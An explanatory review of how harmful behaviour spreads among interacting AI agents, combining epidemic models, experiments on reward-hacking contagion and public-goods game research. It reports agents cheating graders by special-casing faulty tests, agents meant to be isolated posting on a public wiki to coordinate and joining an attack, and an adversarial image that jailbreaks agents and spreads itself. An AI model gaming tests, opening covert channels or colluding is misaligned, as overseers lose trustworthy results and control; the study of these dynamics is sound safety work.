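# How harmful behaviour spreads among interacting AI agents, and what contains it

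## What it means for harmful behaviour to spread between agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and sending messages. It uses the results to choose its next step, often working for hours with little human direction. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where they read and build on one another's work. Harmful behaviour spreads when an act, plan or message from one agent leads another to behave harmfully too. "Harmful" covers any action that breaks a stated rule or damages others, such as cheating on a test, sabotage or an attack. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning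 and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group.

Most of the experimental work concerns reward hacking, a milder behaviour in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests. An agent could honestly hand in correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

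### What an agent reads, and how agents reach one another

Each running session counts as one agent, so a thousand sessions of the same model are a thousand agents. They share the same weights, the numbers inside a model that are set by training and stay fixed while the agent works. But each agent has its own context, which is the text available to the model when it picks its next step, including its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. A session that has just read another agent's successful cheat may therefore act differently from one that has not, even though the weights have not changed.

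An agent's context normally disappears when a session ends. To carry something over, the agent writes it to a memory file, a text file that later sessions can read. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built test agents with two such files, one for notes and one whose contents the software inserts into the model's standing instructions. They wiped the context between sessions, so an idea picked up from another agent survived only if the agent had written it down. A harmful plan can outlast its session in the same way.

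Agents can reach one another through direct messages, team chats and shared files. Vaid's teams had a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, in most conditions with a label of accepted or rejected. Agents that use the same code repository or memory file also read what others have left there. Agents can even communicate through shared services that nobody set up for conversation. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task apparently allowed them to read the web but not to write to it.

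Agents given separate tasks may still be able to communicate. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab (2026) audited 14 public agent-testing set-ups for paths between runs that should be independent. One tool starts each agent in its own container, an isolated software environment, but by default connects the containers to a shared network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read three newly generated markers from it in another. Turning off the receiving container's network access stopped the transfer. Because the researchers supplied the service's address themselves, the test shows that a path exists, but not whether an agent would find it.

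### The steps of contagion

Wu and colleagues borrow their account from epidemiology. They centrally distinguish originating a harmful strategy from adopting one that another agent supplies. Dividing the process further gives five steps.

Spread begins with a *seed*, the first agent in a group to behave harmfully. Seeds can arise on their own, or experimenters can plant them. *Exposure* occurs when another agent's harmful act, plan or message enters an agent's context, so a cheat in a file that no agent opens does not count. *Adoption* occurs when an exposed agent then behaves harmfully itself. The adoption rate is the share of exposed agents that do so, and the base contagion rate is that share without any safeguard against spread. A warning in the agents' instructions may lower the adoption rate well below the base rate.

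*Onward transmission* happens when an agent that has adopted the behaviour exposes further agents to it. The agent need not intend to recruit others. In Vaid's live teams, the software copied every submission into the record, so a cheating agent exposed its teammates by handing in its work. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a more active kind, in which ideas lead the agents that hold them to pass them on. The basic test for infection in their chains of agents checked both whether an agent's files reflected the idea and whether they held directives likely to make the agent spread it when it next woke. Without onward transmission, a single bad example can convert every agent that reads it and still spread no further. The reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent converts in a population not yet affected.

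*Recovery* means that an affected agent returns to permitted behaviour by correcting itself. A recovered agent is not immune and can meet the same example again. *Containment* is any outside measure that lowers seeding, exposure, adoption or the time an agent stays affected, such as cutting a network connection or resetting a session. Wu and colleagues' equations put recovered and contained agents in one category because both have stopped affecting others, but a reset is not evidence that the model can correct itself. An absence of harm is not evidence of this either. When the researchers gave one model the opening portions of a harmful course of action to continue, it did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it also completed none of them safely, as 22 timed out and 38 ended with the task unresolved.

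### Why a low base rate says little about the group

Suppose ten agents each do a task whose grading has a flaw, and each records what it did in a shared log. An agent that hasn't seen another agent cheat will cheat 2 percent of the time, which is the base rate. All ten then read the log before a second task, and an agent that sees another agent's cheat there copies it 90 percent of the time.

The chance that none of the ten agents cheats on the first task is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the log stays clean in about 82 groups out of 100. In the other 18, the log contains at least one cheat, and usually about eight of the remaining nine agents copy it. Leaving aside the few new cheats that would start in the second round, about 17 percent of all agents end up having cheated. Nearly all of them are in a minority of groups where almost every agent cheats. Someone who tested the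 agents one at a time would find the 2 percent rate of cheating but not the 90 percent rate at which agents copy a cheat they see.

Halving the base rate from 2 to 1 percent reduces the number of groups that get a seed from 18 in 100 to about 10, but each of those groups fares as badly as before. Larger groups can offset this gain because they are more likely to contain a seed. Among a hundred agents at 2 percent, the chance of at least one seed is 87 percent. For M independent opportunities, each with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Independence is an idealisation, since agents that share a model or a prompt tend to fail together.

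Wu and colleagues measured a gap of this kind across four models in their main test. Agents did harm in 0 to 5 percent of ordinary tasks. When they took over a run in which a predecessor was about to make a harmful move, and were told only to continue, they did harm in 40 to 95 percent. The predecessor was a model with weakened refusals. The rates are imprecise because each condition consisted of 20 scenarios, each run once. The researchers calculate that no harm in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 14 percent.

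An adoption rate should be compared with a base rate from the same conditions, because a model's base rate can vary between experiments. In Vaid's experiments, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone and 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, a difference of 87 percentage points. In a later experiment, where Vaid controlled what the record contained, 44 percent of agents running the same model cheated with no accepted cheat in view and 96 percent did with one, so exposure added 52 points.

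### Other reasons why many agents misbehave at once

Many agents in a group may cheat without influencing one another. Their behaviour may instead have a *common cause*, such as a shared model, prompt or environment. In the first round of Vaid's experiment, when the teams' shared record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone. Vaid traced the gap to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that a submission would count as accepted once it passed the tests the agents could see. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

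The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that many agents in one company may read the same codebase or website, and that some feature of it could make them all behave harmfully at once. He calls this "environment-agent spread" and distinguishes it from spread between agents. The distinction depends on whether another agent put the feature there. If one did, the behaviour has spread between agents through the environment; otherwise, the agents' behaviour has a common cause.

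A second possibility is *independent discovery*, in which several agents find the same trick separately. METR found that the agent that founded the main message board in July 2026 did not know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Independent discovery overlaps with common cause, since a batch of impossible tasks will lead many agents to look for the same workaround.

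There is also *selection*, where agents already inclined to cheat seek out others who are cheating, so the inclination leads to the exposure. Anderson raises this possibility about the same incident. He argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, and that what they read there may have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. He does not deny that the agents influenced one another, but he considers the strength of that influence unclear, because a high rate of misconduct among agents who were already looking for ways to cheat is weak evidence of how exposure would affect an ordinary agent.

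Randomly assigning which agents see a cheat prevents selection bias, because those who see it are on average no more inclined to cheat than the rest. Vaid's 94 percent appears to come from live teams, in which agents saw whatever their teammates submitted, so exposure was not randomly assigned. If a problem made cheating tempting, earlier agents would have filled the record with cheats, and the next agent would have been tempted too. The rise from 44 to 96 percent is better evidence, because Vaid chose what went into the record in that comparison.

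A control group of agents with no channel between them shows how much misconduct arises without contagion, whether from a common cause or independent discovery. It needs the same model, instructions, tools and tasks as the group under study. The example of the acceptance sentence shows why the instructions must match word for word.

For an incident in a running system, neither of these may be available, leaving only timing as evidence. An agent that cheated before it had read about anyone else's cheating did not copy it, so a log of what each agent read, and when, can rule out contagion in individual cases. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Timing is weaker evidence that contagion did occur. If impossible tasks reach agents in waves, misconduct will also come in waves and look much like spread.

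### Three senses of cooperation

Cooperative agents could make the problem better or worse, depending on which of three things "cooperative" means. One is putting the group's benefit above one's own. If cheating hurts the group, an agent that is cooperative in this sense won't cheat, and the others will have one fewer example to copy. But the effect depends on which group the agent has in mind. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for a "collective" whose aim was to cheat the grader.

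Collaboration is different from the spread of harmful behaviour, but it can help that behaviour spread. Agents that work together divide tasks, share results and build on each other's code. To do this they need channels, and any of these can carry a cheat as easily as a solution. Training for teamwork may also make agents more likely to adopt behaviour they see in other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent played an important role in making them defer to others.

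The remaining sense is helping to uphold rules, by warning teammates or reporting a violation. In one of Vaid's team experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent had also posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 cheated. Closing every channel that agents use to work together would therefore also block warnings from honest agents.

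### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show what follows from given rates of contact, adoption and recovery, and which of these matters most, but the rates must come from other sources. Experiments with people have a much longer history than those with agents and offer tested designs for studying imitation and punishment, though agents may not react as people do. Controlled experiments with AI agents can establish that exposure causes adoption and measure the size of the effect, usually on narrow tasks and starting from a case the researchers planted. In simulated populations, many agents interact over many rounds, which can reveal growth or drift that tests of one agent at a time would miss, but the researchers design the network. Records of running systems show what agents did outside experiments on spread, but they are the least able of these sources to rule out common cause and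 selection. Tests of containment measure how well a safeguard works. They can also check whether harm was spreading through a particular channel, because closing that channel should reduce the harm only if it was.

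## Epidemic models of spread

Epidemiologists use equations to work out when one case of a disease will lead to many, and these equations apply to agents with few changes. Wu and colleagues sort agents into four states. *Susceptible* agents have a clean context. *Exposed* agents have met another agent's harmful behaviour but have neither acted on it nor passed it on. *Infected* (or affected) agents behave harmfully, and *recovered* agents have stopped. Seeds go straight from susceptible to infected.

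### How often a seed appears

The formula from the shared log example, 1 − (1 − p)^M, also works for single decisions. In this case, p is the chance that a clean agent turns harmful at one decision, and M is the total number of decisions the agents make in some period. If p is 1 in 10,000 and fifty agents make 200 decisions each, M is 10,000 and the chance of at least one seed is 63 percent. With ten times as many decisions, a seed is practically certain. The amount of harm that follows from each seed depends on quantities that are not in this formula.

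### From one seed to a chain

The number of contacts an affected agent makes, d, is the rate at which it exposes others multiplied by how long it stays affected. If q is the adoption rate, the reproduction number is R0 = d × q. For example, an agent that exposes two others an hour and stays affected for two hours makes four contacts. If one in five of those contacts adopts the behaviour, R0 is 0.8, and if half do, it is 2.

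When R0 is below 1, chains of copying die out. One seed agent converts R0 others on average, those convert R0² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the seed, is 1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0). At an R0 of 0.8, that is five cases. Most chains are shorter than this average, and a few are much longer.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran a small test of the formula that multiplies contacts by adoption rate, using false claims. They arranged six agents running the model Grok 4.3 so that each had two, four or five neighbours, and ran 36 tasks in each arrangement. The agent that started with the false claim converted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours, respectively. That is a third of its neighbours in each arrangement, so the adoption rate held steady as contacts increased, as the formula requires. In 12 of the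 tasks the researchers let the claim spread further, and it reached 20 percent of the other agents when each had two neighbours and 33 percent when each had four or five. The claim did not take over even when R0 was above 1, though in a group of six an agent soon runs out of others to reach.

Adding contacts doesn't always raise R0. Niu and colleagues prove that R0 stays the same however dense the network is if each agent can send only a fixed amount of text and divides it among its recipients, because each recipient gets less as their number grows. A shared file is different, because every agent that reads it gets the whole of any cheat it contains, however many other agents read it.

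Nobody has measured R0 for the systems in which companies run their agents. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 40 to 95 percent of agents did harm after inheriting a harmful plan, which gives a rough estimate of q. If those rates held elsewhere, R0 would pass 1 once an affected agent exposed, on average, between 1.1 and 2.5 others. But the benchmark did not test whether agents would pass the plan on, and the researchers say that contact and recovery rates must be measured in experiments on whole groups.

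### Above the threshold

When R0 exceeds 1, the expected total number of affected agents has no limit in an infinite population, and in a finite one the behaviour can reach a large share of the agents. It can still die out early by chance. Let x be the probability that the chain from one affected agent dies out, which happens only if the chain from every agent it converts dies out too. If the number of conversions per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent chance events with a fixed average, then x = e^(−R0(1 − x)). At an R0 of 2, x ≈ 0.20, so one affected agent starts a large outbreak about 80 percent of the time.

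That figure depends heavily on the Poisson assumption, under which all affected agents are equally infectious. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* sets out the alternatives that epidemiologists use. If affected agents recover at a constant rate, as in Wu and colleagues' equations, some stay affected much longer than others. The number of agents each one converts then follows a geometric distribution, and the chance of a large outbreak at an R0 of 2 falls to 50 percent. Some diseases spread far more unevenly than this. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10 percent of cases may have caused 80 percent of transmission. If conversions were that uneven and R0 were still 2, a single seed would start a large outbreak only about 11 percent of the time, but the few outbreaks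 that did start would grow explosively.

Early evidence suggests that spread among agents is uneven too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that, in simulations with several models, agents affected early on converted an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, but one converted 19. These averages are imprecise because there were only three runs per model. If a few widely read agents do most of the spreading, harmful behaviour can enter a group many times without spreading far and then reach nearly everyone the next time, with little warning from the earlier cases.

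The threshold at an R0 of 1 is also less sharp in small groups. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven adopted the false claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs at an R0 of 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at 1.2.

### When the base rate matters most, and when transmission does

Suppose seeds keep arriving at rate s and affected agents recover at rate g, so that each stays affected for a time 1/g on average. Below the threshold the number of affected agents, I, settles where arrivals balance recoveries. Recoveries run at gI. Arrivals consist of the seeds, s, plus conversions, which run at R0 × gI because each affected agent converts R0 others over its time 1/g. Setting the two equal gives

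I = (s/g) / (1 − R0).

If one case is seeded each day and each case lasts one day, 10 agents are affected at any time when R0 is 0.9, and 2 when it is 0.5. The table compares three ways of reducing the number affected.

| R0 at the start | Agents affected | With half the seeds | With half the adoption rate | With half the time affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
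| 0.9 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1.82 | 0.91 |

When R0 is low, nearly all the affected agents are seeds, so halving the adoption rate has almost no effect. When R0 is 0.9, most affected agents have copied the behaviour from others, and halving the adoption rate removes four-fifths of the cases. Shortening the time that agents stay affected works best in every row because it reduces both the seeds' own contribution and R0.

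Above the threshold, reducing the number of seeds mainly delays a large outbreak. If a seed arrives every day and each has an 80 percent chance of starting a large outbreak, the average wait for one is 1.25 days. Halving the base rate to one seed every two days raises the average wait to 2.5 days, but the outbreak is just as large. Wu and colleagues make the same point with their equations, in which R0 does not depend on the base rate.

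Even when R0 is high, the base rate matters a great deal in two situations. If agents work in many small, separate groups that last for one task, fewer seeds mean fewer groups that go wrong, as with the shared log. And if one harmful act would be a disaster, it hardly matters whether other agents copy it. For a large, long-lived population where harm adds up, I think transmission is clearly the quantity to measure first.

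### How many agents must be immune

An immune agent never adopts the behaviour, however often it sees it. If a share v of the agents is immune, each contact has a 1 − v chance of reaching an agent that can adopt the behaviour, and the average number of conversions falls from R0 to R0(1 − v). This is below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R0. To bring it below 1, more than half the agents must be immune at an R0 of 2, and more than four in five at an R0 of 5.

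A safeguard that only sometimes works has to cover more agents. If it blocks 80 percent of adoptions and R0 is 2, it has to cover 62.5 percent of agents. If R0 is 5, giving it to every agent would only just reach the threshold.

Many epidemics end partly because people become immune when they recover. Agents gain no such immunity when they recover, so developers would have to build it in.

### Groups that mix different models

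When models in a group differ in how readily they copy others, no single adoption rate describes the group. Wu and colleagues instead use a *next-generation matrix*. Each entry is the average number of agents of one type that an affected agent of a given type converts. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix replaces R0 as the factor by which cases multiply each generation, once the mix of types among cases has stabilised.

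A mixture of agent types can sustain harmful behaviour even if each type looks safe when tested with its own kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for two types. An affected agent of the first type converts an average of 0.75 others of its own type, and one of the second converts 0.45, both below 1. But if an affected agent of either type also converts 0.4 agents of the other, the eigenvalue is 1.03, and the behaviour can keep itself going by passing back and forth between the types.

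The same source gives a second matrix for a system with safeguards, in which the within-class figures fall to 0.35 and 0.12 and the cross-class figures are 0.08 and 0.10. The largest eigenvalue is 0.38, and Wu and colleagues' general formula for cascade size gives a total of 1.7 cases, including the seed, when the seed is in one class and 1.3 when it is in the other. Spread can therefore be contained without reducing any entry to zero. But to work out whether it will be contained in a mixed group, a developer needs the cross-class figures, which means testing each model on the output of every other.

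### Agent Smith: a first application to AI agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied equations of this kind to AI agents two years before Wu and colleagues did. The agents ran on models that read both text and images, and each agent kept an album of recent pictures in memory. The researchers planted a picture that made agents holding it produce harmful text and show the picture to other agents.

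The agents talk in pairs. In every round, half of them, drawn at random, ask questions and the other half answer. Only the questioner can pass the picture on, and it does so with probability β. A carrier loses the picture with probability γ per round. If c is the share of agents that carry it, a given pair consists of a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering with probability c(1 − c). There is one pair for every two agents, so the share in the next round is

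c(next) = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2.

While carriers are rare, each round adds about βc/2 to the share of carriers and removes γc. The picture therefore spreads if β exceeds 2γ and dies out otherwise. In the earlier notation, R0 is β/(2γ), because a carrier asks the questions in only half of its rounds. Above the threshold, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is again 1 − 1/R0. For instance, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R0 is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the picture. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses the same recursion and threshold.

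The number of carriers grows exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach nearly every agent rises only with the logarithm of the population. Gu and colleagues calculate that with perfect transmission and no recovery, a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million. They treat time as continuous, which slightly overstates the speed. In the round-by-round model, carriers multiply by 1.5 per round at the start, so a thousandfold larger population takes about 17 more rounds. The time still rises logarithmically, whereas an attacker who had to compromise the agents one per round would need a billion rounds for the larger population.

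The simulations largely matched the equations. With 256 agents and one planted picture, 14 percent of agents were producing the harmful text in round 8, 91 percent in round 16 and 99 percent in round 24. A run with 1,024 agents took a little longer. The best-known run had a million agents, and almost all of them had behaved harmfully before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 agents, so the run began with the same share of carriers as a run of about a thousand agents with one carrier. It shows that harmful behaviour can spread throughout a population of a million, but it did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds at that size from a single carrier. By the researchers' formula, starting with one carrier would have added about 14 rounds.

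When the researchers allowed only small changes to the picture, it sometimes kept passing between agents at a high rate even though the agents holding it mostly stopped producing the exact harmful text. An observer who counted only harmful outputs would have thought the spread was over.

Two features of the set-up make it an extreme case. First, the researchers had optimised the picture to work on any agent, so β was close to 1, whereas a cheat that an agent stumbles on has not been optimised in this way. Second, recovery involved no judgement, because carriers lost the picture when newer ones pushed it out of a full album. Smaller albums therefore slowed the spread. In one comparison, 54 percent of agents were producing the harmful text in round 16 when albums held two pictures, against 78 percent when they held ten.

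### When one example is not enough

In all the equations so far, each exposure is a separate chance of adoption. If one example converts an agent 10 percent of the time, two convert it 19 percent of the time and five 41 percent. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter proposed instead that each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If that second person's threshold were 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

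In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy call behaviour a complex contagion if an agent adopts it only after exposure to several others who show it. Such behaviour tends to spread well in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also know one another, because several of them can then supply the same example. A simple contagion can spread through a single contact, so repeated exposure within one circle adds nothing, and it spreads better through links to distant parts of the network.

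*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured the probability that an agent would accept a claim about tomorrow's temperature after being told how many of its ten peers had accepted it. As that number rose, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. A plausible claim had a 50 percent chance of acceptance with three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones. In networks of 30 such agents, the claims reached 67 percent of agents when the network was clustered and 43 percent when it was random.

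The agents' instructions may have produced much of this threshold behaviour. The standard agent was told that it tends to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" do, which nearly defines a threshold. Agents with a sceptical persona never accepted the claim, so the same models could also be immune. Both models were small, with three and seven billion parameters.

Elsewhere the evidence for thresholds is mixed. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds of agents that could see and hear one another's alarm. Adding a threshold term to the equations, to test whether alarm needed a critical mass to spread, did not improve the fit. Vaid found that 96 percent of agents cheated when they could see an accepted cheat, so further examples could raise the rate only slightly. Warnings, a stricter model or a more serious violation might reduce the effect of one example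 without removing the effect of five. An experiment that shows each agent a single example could not detect this.

If thresholds do matter for some behaviour, the earlier conclusion about base rates has to change. A lone seed converts almost nobody, so R0 measured from one seed is close to zero, but enough simultaneous seeds can spread the behaviour through the whole population. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had 1,000 agents decide whether to share political posts. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, a post reached at least half the population only if about 6 to 15 percent of agents, depending on the post, shared it from the start. In a population like that, independent seeds at a base rate of 2 percent would almost never set off contagion, but a common cause, such as a faulty task that made 15 percent of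 agents cheat at the same moment, could.

### Where the assumptions fail

The simplest equations assume even mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Agent Smith pairs agents at random, which guarantees even mixing, and its logarithmic spread time depends on this. When Durupinar placed agents in a long line with four alarmed ones at one end, alarm moved along the line as a front at roughly a metre a second. Within 12 metres of the source, 97 percent of agents became alarmed at some point, compared with only 15 percent in the farthest stretch. Where agents can reach only their neighbours, the time to cross the population grows with the population's length rather than the logarithm of its size, and the spread may never get across. Agents that hand work down a chain are closer to this line, while a message board that everyone reads is closer to random pairing.

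Epidemic models can mispredict spread if they use only the fraction of an agent's contacts that have adopted a behaviour and ignore how many contacts it has. Baumann and Starnini asked Mistral 7B to decide whether to share a post after telling it how many of the accounts it followed had done so. When 2 of 10 had, it shared the post at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the fraction got the cascades wrong, especially on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. Predictions that also used the number of contacts matched the full simulations well. Content mattered too. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23 percent of the time for any other post. These agents were told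 to maximise engagement on social media, so the percentages are weak evidence about cheating. But they are a reason not to assume that an adoption rate measured in a small team will hold in a big one.

Exposed agents may also not respond independently. Suppose an affected agent exposes five others, each with a 40 percent chance of adopting the behaviour, so that R0 is 2. If they respond independently, the chance that none adopts is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. But if all five run the same model and read the same file, they may react alike. In the extreme case, they all adopt or all refuse, and the chance that none adopts rises to 60 percent, although the average is still two adoptions and R0 is unchanged. Observing five copies of one model therefore gives much less information about the risk than observing five different models would.

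The basic equations use constant adoption and recovery rates, but the rates clearly changed during Durupinar's evacuation runs. The share of alarmed agents rose from 5 to 47 percent within 20 seconds, then fell and levelled off at about 22 percent once the agents had reached a safe area. No single pair of rates fitted both the rise and the plateau. Equations in which recovered agents can be affected again fitted better than equations with lasting immunity, which don't allow a plateau. Without immunity, the median estimated R0 across runs was 1.4, while the fit with immunity gave 5.0, which Durupinar considers uninterpretable. An R0 for agents therefore means little without the equations used to estimate it.

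Recovery may depend on what the other agents are doing. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that would never abandon the claim, raised their number until everyone believed it, and then removed them. Belief did not decline, because agents surrounded by believers hardly ever gave the claim up. If the rates were constant, belief would have fallen back along the path by which it rose. If cheating behaves like this, removing the agents that started it would not end it once it has taken hold, and a safeguard that would have prevented an outbreak may be too weak to reverse one.

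Many epidemic models also leave out spontaneous cases. *An Agent-Based Epidemiological Model of Incarceration* (Lum, Swarup and colleagues, 2013) treats imprisonment as something that spreads among relatives and friends, to explain why the United States imprisons Black people at a much higher rate than White people. Average sentences for drug possession were 17 months for Black prisoners and 14 for White prisoners. In a simplified version of the model without spontaneous cases, each prisoner leads to 0.061 further imprisonments a month, so a sentence has to last 16.3 months for imprisonment to sustain itself. Only the average sentence for Black prisoners exceeds that threshold, so the model predicts that imprisonment settles at about 3.9 percent in the Black population and eventually disappears in the White population. When Lum and colleagues ran the full simulation with only spontaneous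 cases, the difference in sentences produced a gap of only about 20 percent.

Imprisonment does not disappear in any real population. The simplified equations predict that it would because they leave out spontaneous cases. Suppose that one person in 10,000 goes to prison each month for reasons unrelated to anyone else's imprisonment. The same equations then settle at about 0.9 percent of people in prison for the shorter sentences and 6.3 percent for the longer ones. The difference is still sevenfold, but imprisonment now rises steeply with sentence length around 16.3 months instead of having a sharp threshold there. Agents also have some base rate of spontaneous harmful behaviour, so a group kept just below the threshold would not become free of it. At an R0 of 0.86, the value for the shorter sentences, the group would have about seven times as many affected agents as the spontaneous cases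 alone would produce.

Leaving out spontaneous cases can also inflate the estimate of transmission, because every case must then be attributed to another one. In Durupinar's line of agents, 60 percent of observations showed alarm when agents could perceive one another, compared with 9 percent when they could not. Lum and colleagues took their transmission rates from a survey of how many prisoners had relatives in prison. Relatives often have similar incomes and live in the same neighbourhood, under the same police force, and any of these could put several of them in prison without one case leading to another. An estimate of R0 for agents based on how often teammates cheat together would likewise count cheating caused by a faulty test they all faced as contagion.

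## Cooperation, imitation and punishment: game theory and experiments with people

Epidemic equations take an adoption rate as given. Game theorists and experimental economists have studied what individuals gain by behaving badly and how much their choices depend on what others do, which might explain that rate. They have also tested whether a group can stop bad behaviour without an outside authority.

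### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a project that benefits the whole group. In the version behind most of the experiments below, four players receive 20 tokens each. Every token put into the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including the giver, so giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, whatever the others did, which economists call free riding.

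Suppose players copy whoever earned the most. After one round with a single free rider, the other three see that it earned 44 while they earned 24, and they stop giving. All four then earn 20, so copying the top earner has made everyone poorer, including the original free rider.

Free riding can also spread among players who ignore earnings and copy others. Suppose three players match the group's average from the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. The three start by giving 20 tokens each, so the average is 15. They each give 15 in the next round, and the average drops to 11.25. It keeps falling by a quarter each round, to about 1.1 in the tenth.

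If the free rider leaves after the third round, the remaining players each contribute 8.4 in every later round, because they only match the previous average. Removing the free rider therefore stops the decline but does not reverse it. Contributions recover only if someone gives more than the last average or the players forget what it was.

### How closely people match one another

Many people match others' contributions, though seldom exactly. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play the four-person game once. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group, the researchers picked one player at random and replaced that player's first choice with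 their table entry for the average first choice of the other three. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money. Because the students played only once, they could not profit by giving generously to encourage the others to give more later.

Half of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 percent, entered zero in every row. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only 4 of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and 12 percent of this group's entries were higher than the others' contributions.

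Because of this shortfall, contributions could fall even in a group without free riders. If all four players gave 90 percent of the last average, contributions of 20 tokens would fall to 18, then 16.2, and to about 7 after ten rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that free riders and imperfect matching together explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. They call this explanation tentative because their students played only once and it assumes that people's tables don't change with experience. The decline itself is well established. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which players began by giving 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

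The tables can also be used to study copying in general. They record how each person would respond to every level of exposure, whereas an adoption rate records only how many people respond to one level. Granovetter's thresholds are a special case in which a person switches from no to yes at a single level of exposure.

### Punishing free riders

Fehr and Gächter tested whether players could stop the decline by fining one another. In their experiment, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had given and could then assign points to any of them. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a newly drawn group every round.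 The screen shuffled the order of the other players each round, so nobody could build up a reputation.

Even small fines can make free riding less profitable than contributing. If three players give everything and each assigns the fourth one punishment point, the free rider's earnings drop from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing everything. But a selfish player would not spend a token on punishment, because in newly drawn groups any benefit from reforming a free rider goes almost entirely to strangers.

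Players punished all the same, and contributions rose sharply. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Punishment | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly drawn each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Newly drawn each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same throughout | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same throughout | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment. In the final round without it, 53 percent of the same people gave nothing.

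The conditions also differed in what players could see, which could have confounded this comparison. Without punishment, players saw only the group's total, not what each person had given. In the longer working paper behind the article, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report two extra sessions in which players saw individual contributions but could not punish. These players gave the same amounts as those who saw only totals, so seeing individual contributions did not by itself produce the rise.

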